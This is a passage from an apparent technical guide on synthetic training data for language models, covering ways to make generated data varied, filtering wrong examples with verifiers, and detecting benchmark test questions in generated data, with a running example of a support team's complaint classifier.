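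Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which prompts the generator for five responses and the probability of each. The prompt can ask for responses from the full range of possibilities or only for unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one famous joke, but that it becomes a range of jokes when the prompt asks for a distribution.

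This was tested by generating 1,000 competition maths questions with each of two generators. Another model wrote the solutions, and three small models were trained on the questions and solutions. The table shows their average accuracy on three sets of real problems.

| How the questions were generated | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 32.8% |
| One per call | 30.6% |
| Five per call | 34.3% |
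| Five per call, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5% |

Student models trained on questions generated one at a time did worse than those with no training. Asking for five questions together accounts for 3.7 points of the improvement, and including the probabilities adds another 1.8.

It is uncertain whether asking for probabilities adds any benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers in one call. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked plainly and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. Asking for several texts at once is therefore the safer recommendation, though Zhang and colleagues warn that quality drops if the number is too high.

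### Remembering earlier calls

Asking for several texts prevents repetition only within one call. Lingo and Chhajer extend the generator's memory across calls with a method called Dynamic Context Evolution:

1. The generator writes five ideas and estimates, for each, how likely another model would be to suggest it. The method discards ideas rated 0.10 or higher.
2. It embeds the remaining ideas and rejects any whose cosine similarity to an accepted idea is above 0.85.
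3. It rebuilds the prompt with the ten latest ideas, five from overcrowded areas, and a count of ideas per category.
4. Each new prompt also uses one of four strategies in turn, such as filling the emptiest categories or imposing an extreme constraint.

The method reduced near-duplicates between early and late calls to zero, but this was bound to happen because the study defines a near-duplicate by the same similarity limit of 0.85 that the filter uses. Removing duplicates alone also gave zero. The more practical benefit of the prompt changes is that fewer texts are wasted. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of ideas rejected as duplicates fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. The probability estimates have less support, since they had almost no correlation (−0.065) with how far an idea was from the average one.

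Strict filtering can also leave too little data. For exam questions in five categories, the 0.85 limit left 54 training examples, and a classifier trained on them reached an F1 of 12.7%. Relaxing the limit to 0.90 left 164 and raised F1 to 44.9%. For packaging ideas, the relaxed limit gave a worse result, partly because it let in more categories with fewer examples each.

### Several generators

Different models tend to produce different kinds of text, so combining their outputs should make the data more varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* compared answers from one Llama model with answers from four models of similar size, including Llama. It used the answers to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

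The main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Student models trained on data from four generators predicted new human-written answers better than those trained on data from one, and better than the original models. Their own output also became slightly more varied. When the original 8-billion-parameter model scored the students' answers, average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one generator's data, 1.38 after four, and 2.68 after human data. Using several generators therefore recovered only a small part of the variety in human text.

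The single generator in this comparison was always a Llama model, like the student, so the benefit could come from learning from another family of models rather than from using more generators. A developer could check this by training a Llama student on data from only one of the other three generators.

### Optimising for diversity alone

Diversity is easy to measure, so a developer can search for the prompt that scores highest on it. El-Hajjami and Salinesi also tried this. One copy of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a batch of requirements, a program scored the batch by the average distance between its embeddings, and another copy suggested changes to the prompt. After three rounds, the researchers used the prompt with the highest score.

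The optimised prompts consistently produced more varied wording than the ordinary 20-per-call prompt, but the students did better on some tasks and worse on others. This makes sense because the diversity score rises with any difference between texts, including unrealistic wording and examples that don't fit their label. Diversity scores are useful for spotting repetition, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a better student.

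### A sampling plan for the complaints

The support team's prompt already requests ten complaints per call. It can now add a list of ten attribute combinations, one for each complaint, which a program draws beforehand. *NeMo Data Designer* supports this kind of plan directly, with values drawn from distributions that the user specifies and a small preview before the full run. For the safety class, the plan could be:

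| Attribute | Values | How to draw them |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 20 hazards from product manuals, warning labels and the generator's suggestions | Equally, 50 complaints each |
| Product | Products that could have the hazard, with their catalogue descriptions | At random |
| Length | Short, medium, long | In the proportions found in the inbox |
| Tone | Angry, worried, matter-of-fact | In the proportions found in the inbox |
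| Situation | Using it at work, buying for a child, writing for a relative | Equally |

Equal shares make rare hazards more common in the synthetic data than in reality. This is reasonable because missing a hazard could be serious, but there is no similar reason to exaggerate rare tones or lengths. The team should also remove values that could fit more than one class. For example, "broken glass in the parcel" could also be a delivery complaint, so the class definitions need to make clear where it belongs.

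Staff can also search the thousands of unlabelled messages in the inbox for ones similar to the two known safety complaints. They can label any they find, remove personal details and use them as further examples. Even a few would add real hazards that nobody thought to list.

The team can start with 50 complaints, read them, and correct the attributes. During the full run, a program compares each new complaint with the accepted ones in its class and rejects near-copies. The similarity limit could start at 0.90, but embedding models differ, so someone should read pairs just above and below it. If the generator keeps repeating itself on one hazard, 30 varied complaints are better than 50 that include 20 rewordings.

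To check the result, the team can compare the Vendi score of its 25 real billing complaints with the average score of random groups of 25 generated ones. The groups have to be the same size because the score can't exceed the number of texts. Two real safety complaints are too few for this comparison. The more important test is still to train one student on data from the plan and another on the same amount of data from the original prompt. If their macro-F1 on real messages is about equal, the extra attributes aren't worth maintaining.

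## Removing wrong examples

The sampling plan makes the support team's complaints more varied, but some of them will still be wrong. Generated data can contain several kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A label that does not fit | A "delivery" complaint in which the customer really wants a refund |
| Text that does not belong to the task | A "complaint" that reads like a product description |
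| An invented fact | An answer about a warranty gives a period that the warranty doesn't mention |
| An unsolvable problem | A question asks what three chargers cost without giving any price |
| An incomplete answer | "x = 3", when x = −1 also solves the equation |
| A right answer with false reasoning | "Cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4" |

### Errors a student tolerates and errors it learns

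Errors that follow a pattern do more harm in training than scattered errors, which tend to cancel out. If one complaint in ten has a randomly chosen wrong label, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. But if every complaint about a late refund is labelled "delivery", the student will label real ones the same way. Invented facts and unsolvable problems are probably most harmful when they recur, because the student can learn to make up information it doesn't have.

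Reasoning errors in training examples can do surprisingly little harm to a strong student model. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 long solutions to mathematical problems, then repeated the training with solutions they had damaged in various ways. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition and other difficult problems.

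| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Solutions with correct answers | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions, all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps deleted except the final write-up | 49.5% |

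Training on solutions with wrong answers gave two-thirds of the full gain, while shuffling the steps removed the gain entirely. The student model could probably do the mathematics already and was mainly learning to work at length, check itself and try another approach, all of which a solution with a wrong answer can still demonstrate. The result may not hold when the examples teach something the model has yet to learn.

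Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained much smaller models from scratch on generated school mathematics. When they paired each problem with the reasoning from an unrelated one, followed by the right answer, the model still solved 82% of problems like those in training. A model trained on answers alone solved 88%, and one trained on valid reasoning solved nearly all. On longer problems, with 20 operations, the three models solved 17%, 18% and 83% respectively. The false reasoning did not help, and a test made up mainly of short problems would have hidden most of the shortfall compared with valid reasoning.

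### What a filter keeps

A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects a generated example. Suppose 70% of 10,000 examples are right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 6,650 right examples and 600 wrong ones, so 7,250 remain and 91.7% of them are right. In general, if a is the share of examples that are right, φ the share of right ones accepted and ψ the share of wrong ones accepted, then

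share right after filtering = aφ / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ)

The result depends heavily on how accurate the generator is. If 30% of the examples had been right, the same verifier would have raised that share to only 67%.

The formula doesn't show which right examples the verifier rejects. Suppose 400 of the 7,000 right ones describe rare hazards, and 300 of the 350 wrongly rejected ones come from this group:

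| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, common cases | 6,600 | 6,550 |
| Right, rare cases | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | 600 |
| Share right | 70% | 91.7% |
| Rare cases as a share of the dataset | 4% | 1.4% |

The filter has removed three-quarters of the examples the team most wanted. Even a perfect verifier can reduce the share of hard problems in the data. If a generator solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of each, the filtered data will contain nine solutions to easy problems for every solution to a hard one. A developer can compensate by generating more attempts at the hard problems.

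The support team can measure its verifier by having staff judge 200 generated complaints and comparing their judgments with the verifier's. If staff find that 60 complaints are wrong and the verifier accepts 12 of those, the estimate of ψ is 20%, although the true figure could plausibly be from 12% to 32%. The team should also calculate the acceptance rate for each hazard and read the rejected complaints wherever that rate is low.

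### Running code and comparing answers

The most reliable checks don't use a language model to judge correctness. For code, a program runs each generated solution on a set of tests and keeps the solutions that pass. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. The generator can make many attempts at each problem, since checking them takes little compute.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much a known answer can help. They trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its single best guess was within 1% of the correct answer for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%, so the model's probabilities often failed to identify a good answer when it had produced one.

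A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues could check every step of their models' solutions because their problems came with a full record of which quantities depend on which. They trained a model only on valid reasoning. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and this rose to 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. Just over half of those invalid solutions contained no arithmetic or formatting errors and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. A developer who generates problems harder than the generator's own training data and checks only the answers could therefore keep a lot of invalid reasoning.

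Tests for code have a similar weakness. They cover only some inputs, and if a model wrote the tests as well as the solution, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Answering the question again

If there is no known answer, a developer can have the generator answer each question several times and keep the questions on which most answers agree. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the developer keeps a question when two answers match:

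| Wrong answers | Matching pairs that are right |
|---|---|
| Independent and spread evenly over ten values | 98% |
| Independent, but always the same value | 84% |
| The same wrong answer every time, on the same 30% of questions | 70% |

Having a model check its own examples achieves nothing if it always agrees with itself. Using a different model or method for the check makes it less likely that the same error occurs in both the example and the check. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) gives the example of an equation with two solutions. When a model explains its first answer, it confirms that x = 3 works but misses x = −1, whereas solving the equation again from the beginning gives both. The paper's method keeps examples that it can correct and drops those with unresolved contradictions.

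*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) applies the same idea to individual reasoning steps. It compares many solutions to a problem, keeps the steps that most of them share and removes the rest. This could remove errors that answer matching misses, but it could also remove valid steps that are unusual.

### Converting the text back

Developers can run a round-trip check on data made by reverse prompting, in which a model tries to convert the generated text back into the answer it came from. For a database question, the model writes a new query from the question, and a program compares its results with those of the original query. But developers often use reverse prompting because models are bad at the forward task, so a failed check may mean that the model made a mistake on a correct example.

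In classification, the equivalent is to predict the label from the text and discard examples whose intended label seems unlikely. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, tested such a filter on reviews generated with ZeroGen's method, using an LSTM, the small network without pretraining, as the student. The table also includes their own method, SunGen, which learns a weight for each example.

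| Reviews | Generated labels that are correct | Student, unfiltered data | Student, unlikely labels removed | Student, SunGen | Student, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 75.9% | 71.5% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Amazon | 93.6% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Yelp | 94.5% | 85.0% | 76.9% | 89.1% | 91.3% |

The simple filter helped on IMDb, where about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but did serious harm on Amazon and Yelp. This is probably because the Amazon and Yelp data contained few wrong labels, so the filter mostly removed correct but difficult examples.

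### Learning a weight for each example

SunGen avoids a fixed threshold by adjusting the weights according to how well the student does:

1. Every generated example starts with a weight of 0.5.
2. The student trains on the examples, with each one's error multiplied by its weight.
3. The method tests the student on a separate set of generated examples.
4. It raises the weights of examples that helped and lowers those of examples that did harm, then repeats the process, 50 times in all.

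As in ProGen, the separate set contains wrong labels, so the method needs a measure of error that tolerates them. The usual measure, −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the label, becomes very large when a student confidently gives the right answer and the label is wrong. SunGen instead uses one proportional to 1 − p. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, and there are K classes, the expected error is

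(1 − eK/(K − 1)) × (error with correct labels) + constant

As long as the first factor is positive, the same student scores best whether or not the labels contain errors. With two classes, this requires fewer than half the labels to be wrong. The argument does not cover errors that follow a pattern.

Across eight tasks, SunGen raised the LSTM's average accuracy from 74.4% to 81.6%. DistilBERT improved less, from 83.2% to 86.0%, probably because pretraining had already made it less sensitive to wrong labels. On IMDb, an LSTM trained on 20,000 selected reviews scored 80.0%, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a million unfiltered reviews. On Amazon and Yelp, the LSTM needed 100,000 selected reviews to do better than with a million unfiltered ones.

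The gain on IMDb may be smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues report 71.5% for the LSTM with unfiltered data, but ZeroGen reports 79.8% with the same generator and number of examples. The gain over that score is about 4 points instead of 13.

On Amazon and Yelp, the share of correct labels was about 4 or 5 points lower in the data SunGen selected than in the unfiltered data, but the selected data produced better students. Some of the apparent errors may be difficult reviews that the classifier used to check labels got wrong. Either way, choosing the filter with the highest measured correctness would have produced a worse student.

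### Correcting labels instead of discarding examples

Another way to keep difficult examples is to correct them. In *TarGEN*, Gupta, Scaria and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate versions of eight language-understanding tasks. The model first invents settings and building blocks, such as a word with several meanings, and then writes an example to fit a given label. Finally, it receives the example with the task instructions and a few worked cases, judges whether the label is correct, and replaces the label if not.

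The researchers trained five student models separately on the generated data and the original human data, then tested them on the original test sets. Averaged over the tasks, every student scored 1.1 to 1.7 points higher with the generated data. These gains don't show how much the relabelling contributed, because the generated data also had more balanced classes. GPT-3.5 may also have seen these public test sets in pretraining.

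Most labels stayed the same, but the model changed many in two tasks that involve working out who a pronoun refers to. These tasks are harder, so the model's corrections may also be less reliable. Relabelling is most likely to make a dataset worse when a model is better at writing examples for a given label than at recognising the label, as GPT-3.5 seemed to be with emotions in tweets.

### Judges and signals from training

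For open-ended tasks, a developer can prompt a model to score examples against written criteria, then keep the highest-scoring ones. Instruction backtranslation used this method, and only the selected pairs improved the student model. Before relying on a model as a judge, a developer should compare its scores with human scores on a sample, partly because judges can favour text from related models.

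The student's own training can also help to identify bad examples. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, recorded three numbers for each example. Confidence is the average probability that the student gives to the intended label over the course of training, variability is the standard deviation of that probability, and correctness is how often the label is the student's top choice. If a student choosing between two classes gives the label probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 at four points in training, its confidence is 0.65, its variability 0.29 and its correctness 0.75. (Correctness here measures agreement with the label, which may itself be wrong.)

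Lago and colleagues then used each measure to select a third of the data at a time and trained student models on it. With generated data, the examples with the highest correctness tended to work best, especially on out-of-distribution tests. The hardest examples and those with the highest confidence generally gave weak results, but students trained on human data did well even with the high-confidence examples. One explanation is that easy generated examples repeat the same obvious cues and lack the useful variety of easy human ones. Selection rules developed on human data may therefore fail on generated data. The measurements also varied more between student models when the data was generated, so a developer should make them with a model similar to the one that will be trained on the data.

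### When selection is enough

Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a verifier has to be. In their simplified setting, there are two classes, a simple student and unlimited data, and both kinds of label error are equally common. The student learns the task perfectly if the generator's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite if it is above. This is the same as requiring that most of the accepted examples are right. The verifier in the earlier example has p* = 1/(1 + 0.20/0.95) ≈ 0.83, so it could cope with a generator that is wrong 83% of the time. With no filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 0.5.

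With real students and limited data, the change is gradual. In the eigenvalue task, a student trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 correct ones. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Students began to beat the generator when p* was about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Such a weak filter was probably enough because many wrong answers were close to correct. About two-thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the correct value.

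News summaries were a harder test, because there is no single right answer. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all of them. They trained new students on summaries chosen in different ways:

- The eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones gave a better student than the complete set of human summaries did.
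- Summaries that Llama 2 itself found most probable gave a better student than the generator.
- Summaries that Llama 3 found most probable worked no better than a random selection, although Llama 3 writes better summaries.

The first result shows that generated data can beat human data, but the selection method needs a human summary of every article, so it saves no human work. The test also scored summaries by the words they shared with human ones, which favours data selected by the same measure. The Llama 3 result suggests that general ability is a poor basis for choosing a verifier. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the particular generator's good output from its bad output, which a developer can estimate from a small labelled sample before any training.

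Code and mathematics gain most from selection because their checks can have a ψ close to zero and don't repeat the generator's mistakes. For sarcasm or tone, the only available verifiers are people, who are expensive, and other models, which may make the same mistakes as the generator.

### What studies seldom measure

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, examined which properties researchers measure. Of seven studies of reasoning data, five checked whether answers were correct, but only one fully checked whether the reasoning supported them. Two partly measured whether quality held up when the problems changed, but none measured this directly.

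Zhang and colleagues chose eight studies of text data to represent different methods. None used a dedicated measure of whether the text was well formed, two measured whether statements followed from their sources, and one measured safety. Because of how the studies were chosen, these counts don't describe the whole field. Three of the studies concern collections of web text, where some of these measures matter less.

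Only one study in each group fully checked for contamination, which means test items in the training data. The filters described above would not remove a test question copied with its correct answer, because it is a correct example.

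## Finding test questions in generated data

A student model that has trained on a test question can answer it from memory, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions. This contamination mainly affects benchmarks, the public sets of test questions that developers use to compare models.

### How test questions get in

Test questions can end up in generated data without anyone copying them, because the generator may have been trained on the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four pretrained models by giving them some solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set with their correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. Over many runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, including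 a misspelling in one of the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. An ordinary request for training examples doesn't put the model in the middle of a test like this, so the figures measure how much a generator can reproduce rather than how often it will.

Seeds can also contain test questions, because web pages quote them. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a method for generating textbooks from retrieved documents. The researchers flagged any text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question. This filter caught 12,825 source documents and 579 finished books, about 0.07% of the text in each case. In *MiST* (2026), a project to train models for cybersecurity, a similar filter removed 3.8% of the training samples. Most of the removed samples were synthetic texts seeded from public catalogues of attacks and software flaws, which the benchmarks also refer to. Some of these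 texts may have shared only an identifier and standard wording with a test question.

Finally, a generator asked for problems in the style of a benchmark may produce close equivalents of real test questions. With easy tasks this can happen by chance. HumanEval includes a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, as does almost any large collection of beginners' exercises. Harder problems can overlap too. *SAND-Math* (2025) generated difficult mathematics questions, searched the web for each one, and discarded the 4% that had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to any of the top ten results.

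### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate contains the test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate words the same underlying problem differently. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through it in a loop. In the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, the researchers found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two solutions share little text, but a model that has learned the training example can solve the test question.

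Under their definition, a training item is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. A more general training problem therefore counts, but one that covers only part of the test question does not. Some duplicates look unrelated. For example, one test question is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and a training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the string question into a special case of the list question.

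### Rephrased test questions in 2023

The usual check for contamination is word overlap. OpenAI's researchers, for example, looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both GPT-3's training data and test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed how easily this check can miss contamination. They had a language model reword test questions, and reword them again whenever a filter still detected the original. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

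| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, programming | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions also raised the score, to 80.9%. These are worst cases, because the models trained on the complete test set, and for MMLU they went through it 16 times.

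A filter that looked for matching runs of ten words detected none of the reworded questions. Embeddings detected most of the English ones, but no single similarity threshold suited every subject, because one low enough to catch reworded sociology questions would also flag many unrelated algebra questions. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the training items closest to each test question, then had GPT-4 judge whether each pair was the same question. This method achieved an F1 of at least 0.94 on three MMLU subjects.

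The method also detected reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, an existing dataset of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model generated with Self-Instruct. One of these problems was to compute the sum of the integers from 1 to n.

### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar method on a larger scale, with their broader definition of a duplicate. They embedded all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes altogether. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest items from each of five training datasets. A Gemini model judged whether these were duplicates, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs it accepted.

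They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They also found that the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained exact duplicates of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably because of the duplicates. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

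The MBPP result looks reliable, because for about 90% of the problems the closest training item was a duplicate. For CodeForces this was true of only 28%, so the 76% result depends on judging many more candidates per problem. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of pairs, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false match for 63% of problems. The second judge should have removed many such errors. However, the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, and the search left out 99% of the pretraining data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

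They also sorted a large sample of the duplicates by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The opposite problem, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
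| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Whether the last type should count as contamination is debatable. Textbooks use one problem to teach an algorithm that readers can apply to others, and most people would call that learning. Under a narrower definition, the share of CodeForces problems with a duplicate would probably be well below 76%.

Standard filters missed almost all of these duplicates. The most effective filter, which looks for matching runs of 50 characters as OpenAI did for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Five methods combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs, and seven combined removed 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch before the comparison.

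### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, and they used only its murder mysteries, in which the model has to identify the killer. As a control, they also trained on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were closest to those of the test questions.

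| Benchmark and training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| **ZebraLogic**: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Semantic duplicates, reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
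| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| **MBPP**: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR but stayed flat on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the benchmark's other questions but not at the broader skill. Because similar texts gave no such gain, they conclude that similarity of topic cannot explain the gain on MuSR.

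That control is weaker than it looks, because the closest texts to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none were mysteries of this kind. For ZebraLogic, most of the closest texts were much easier puzzles. The training data contained no duplicates of the other half of MuSR, so the gain there must come from something the mysteries have in common, such as their format or the reasoning they need. A better control would be new mysteries that don't duplicate any test question. If those raised the score as much, a developer who asks for problems in a benchmark's style could inflate the score without any test questions in the data. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered, as exact duplicates of MuSR raised accuracy to 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and to 82.5% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

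The other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most altered ones hurt performance. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but they also raised accuracy on HumanEval, the related benchmark, by nearly 12 points, whereas shallow generalisation would have produced a smaller gain there than on MBPP.

Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test question. They took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 questions after ten passes through the data.

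| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points for all three models. But the rate of duplicates comes from simple programming exercises, which are very common in training data, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Olmo 3 had gained nothing after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the model without duplicates got worse.

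Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their related benchmarks are poor controls. Olmo 3 scores 28% on the one for MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show improvement. The one for ZebraLogic contains science questions instead of logic puzzles. They also fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and full training may give different results. Olmo 3's data contains relatively little deliberately rephrased text, so they expect duplicates to be more common in other companies' training data.

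### An audit procedure

These studies suggest an audit in five steps:

1. **Word overlap.** Remove template text that recurs throughout the dataset, then search for runs of 8 to 13 words shared with test questions. This is cheap and finds direct copies.
2. **Embedding search.** For each test question, list the ten closest training items that remain. Use a multilingual embedding model if the data might contain translations.
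3. **A judge on the closest pairs.** Ask a strong model whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test question. With 1,000 test questions and a million training items there are a billion possible pairs, but the judge sees only 10,000. Have people check a sample of its decisions.
4. **A related benchmark.** Train one student with the generated data and one without it, and compare them on the target benchmark and on a related one where both score well above chance. A gain on the target alone is a warning sign.
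5. **Newly written questions.** Test both students on questions that people wrote after the generator's training ended and kept out of every prompt.

The judge is necessary because no similarity score can confirm that a pair is a duplicate. Even among the Olmo 3 pairs with cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

NVIDIA used a version of the first three steps for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The team tested it on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated item. On the real data, the audit removed 20,671 samples, which made up only 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of all the benchmark questions.

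A clean result from the first step alone is weak evidence that a dataset contains no test questions. *K2-Horizon* reports scanning its training data for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks and finding matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of it. It notes that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, which generated data is especially likely to contain. In the Olmo 3 study, a 13-word filter caught 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. At that rate, a dataset with 100 such duplicates would pass with no matches about 90% of the time. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that solution fragments and discussions of a question can point to its answer.

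New questions avoid this problem, but they may differ in difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on altered versions of them. One model's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and the other's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. The last step therefore needs both students, because the drop in score for the student trained without the generated data shows how much harder the new questions are.

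The support team's test messages are private, so the generator has probably never seen them. The seed examples are a greater risk. When staff search the inbox for more safety complaints to use as seeds, they have to exclude the 200 test messages and any other messages from the same customers about the same incidents. A generated complaint about a melting charger isn't contamination just because a test message mentions one, since the data is meant to cover real hazards. It would be a concern if the complaint also repeated the details of that customer's case.

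### When there is nothing in the data to find

A generator's knowledge of a benchmark might reach the student even through unrelated text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including those used in the test. They then trained an even smaller Qwen model on number sequences generated by the first, and the smaller model's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 29.8%. When the numbers came from a generator that had not trained on GPQA, the score was 28.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between 28.3% and 29.8% is only three answers.

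When the generator wrote ordinary responses to instructions instead of numbers, the difference was ten answers. On ARC-Challenge, a larger science test, number sequences gave a much clearer difference, 56.3% against 47.4%. But that generator had trained only on the benchmark's separate training questions, so it could not have passed on memorised test answers. The evidence that contamination itself spreads this way is therefore weak. If it does, searching the student's training data would not reveal it, but testing the student on newly written questions could.

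## What the student inherits from the generator

A student can learn things from generated data that have nothing to do with its task. Some of these are visible in the data, such as wrong labels, invented facts or the regional bias in ChatGPT's news articles, and a developer can find them by reading and counting. A student also copies the generator's style, which people and judge models can mistake for quality. In some experiments, students have acquired traits that nobody could find by reading the data.

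### Style without knowledge

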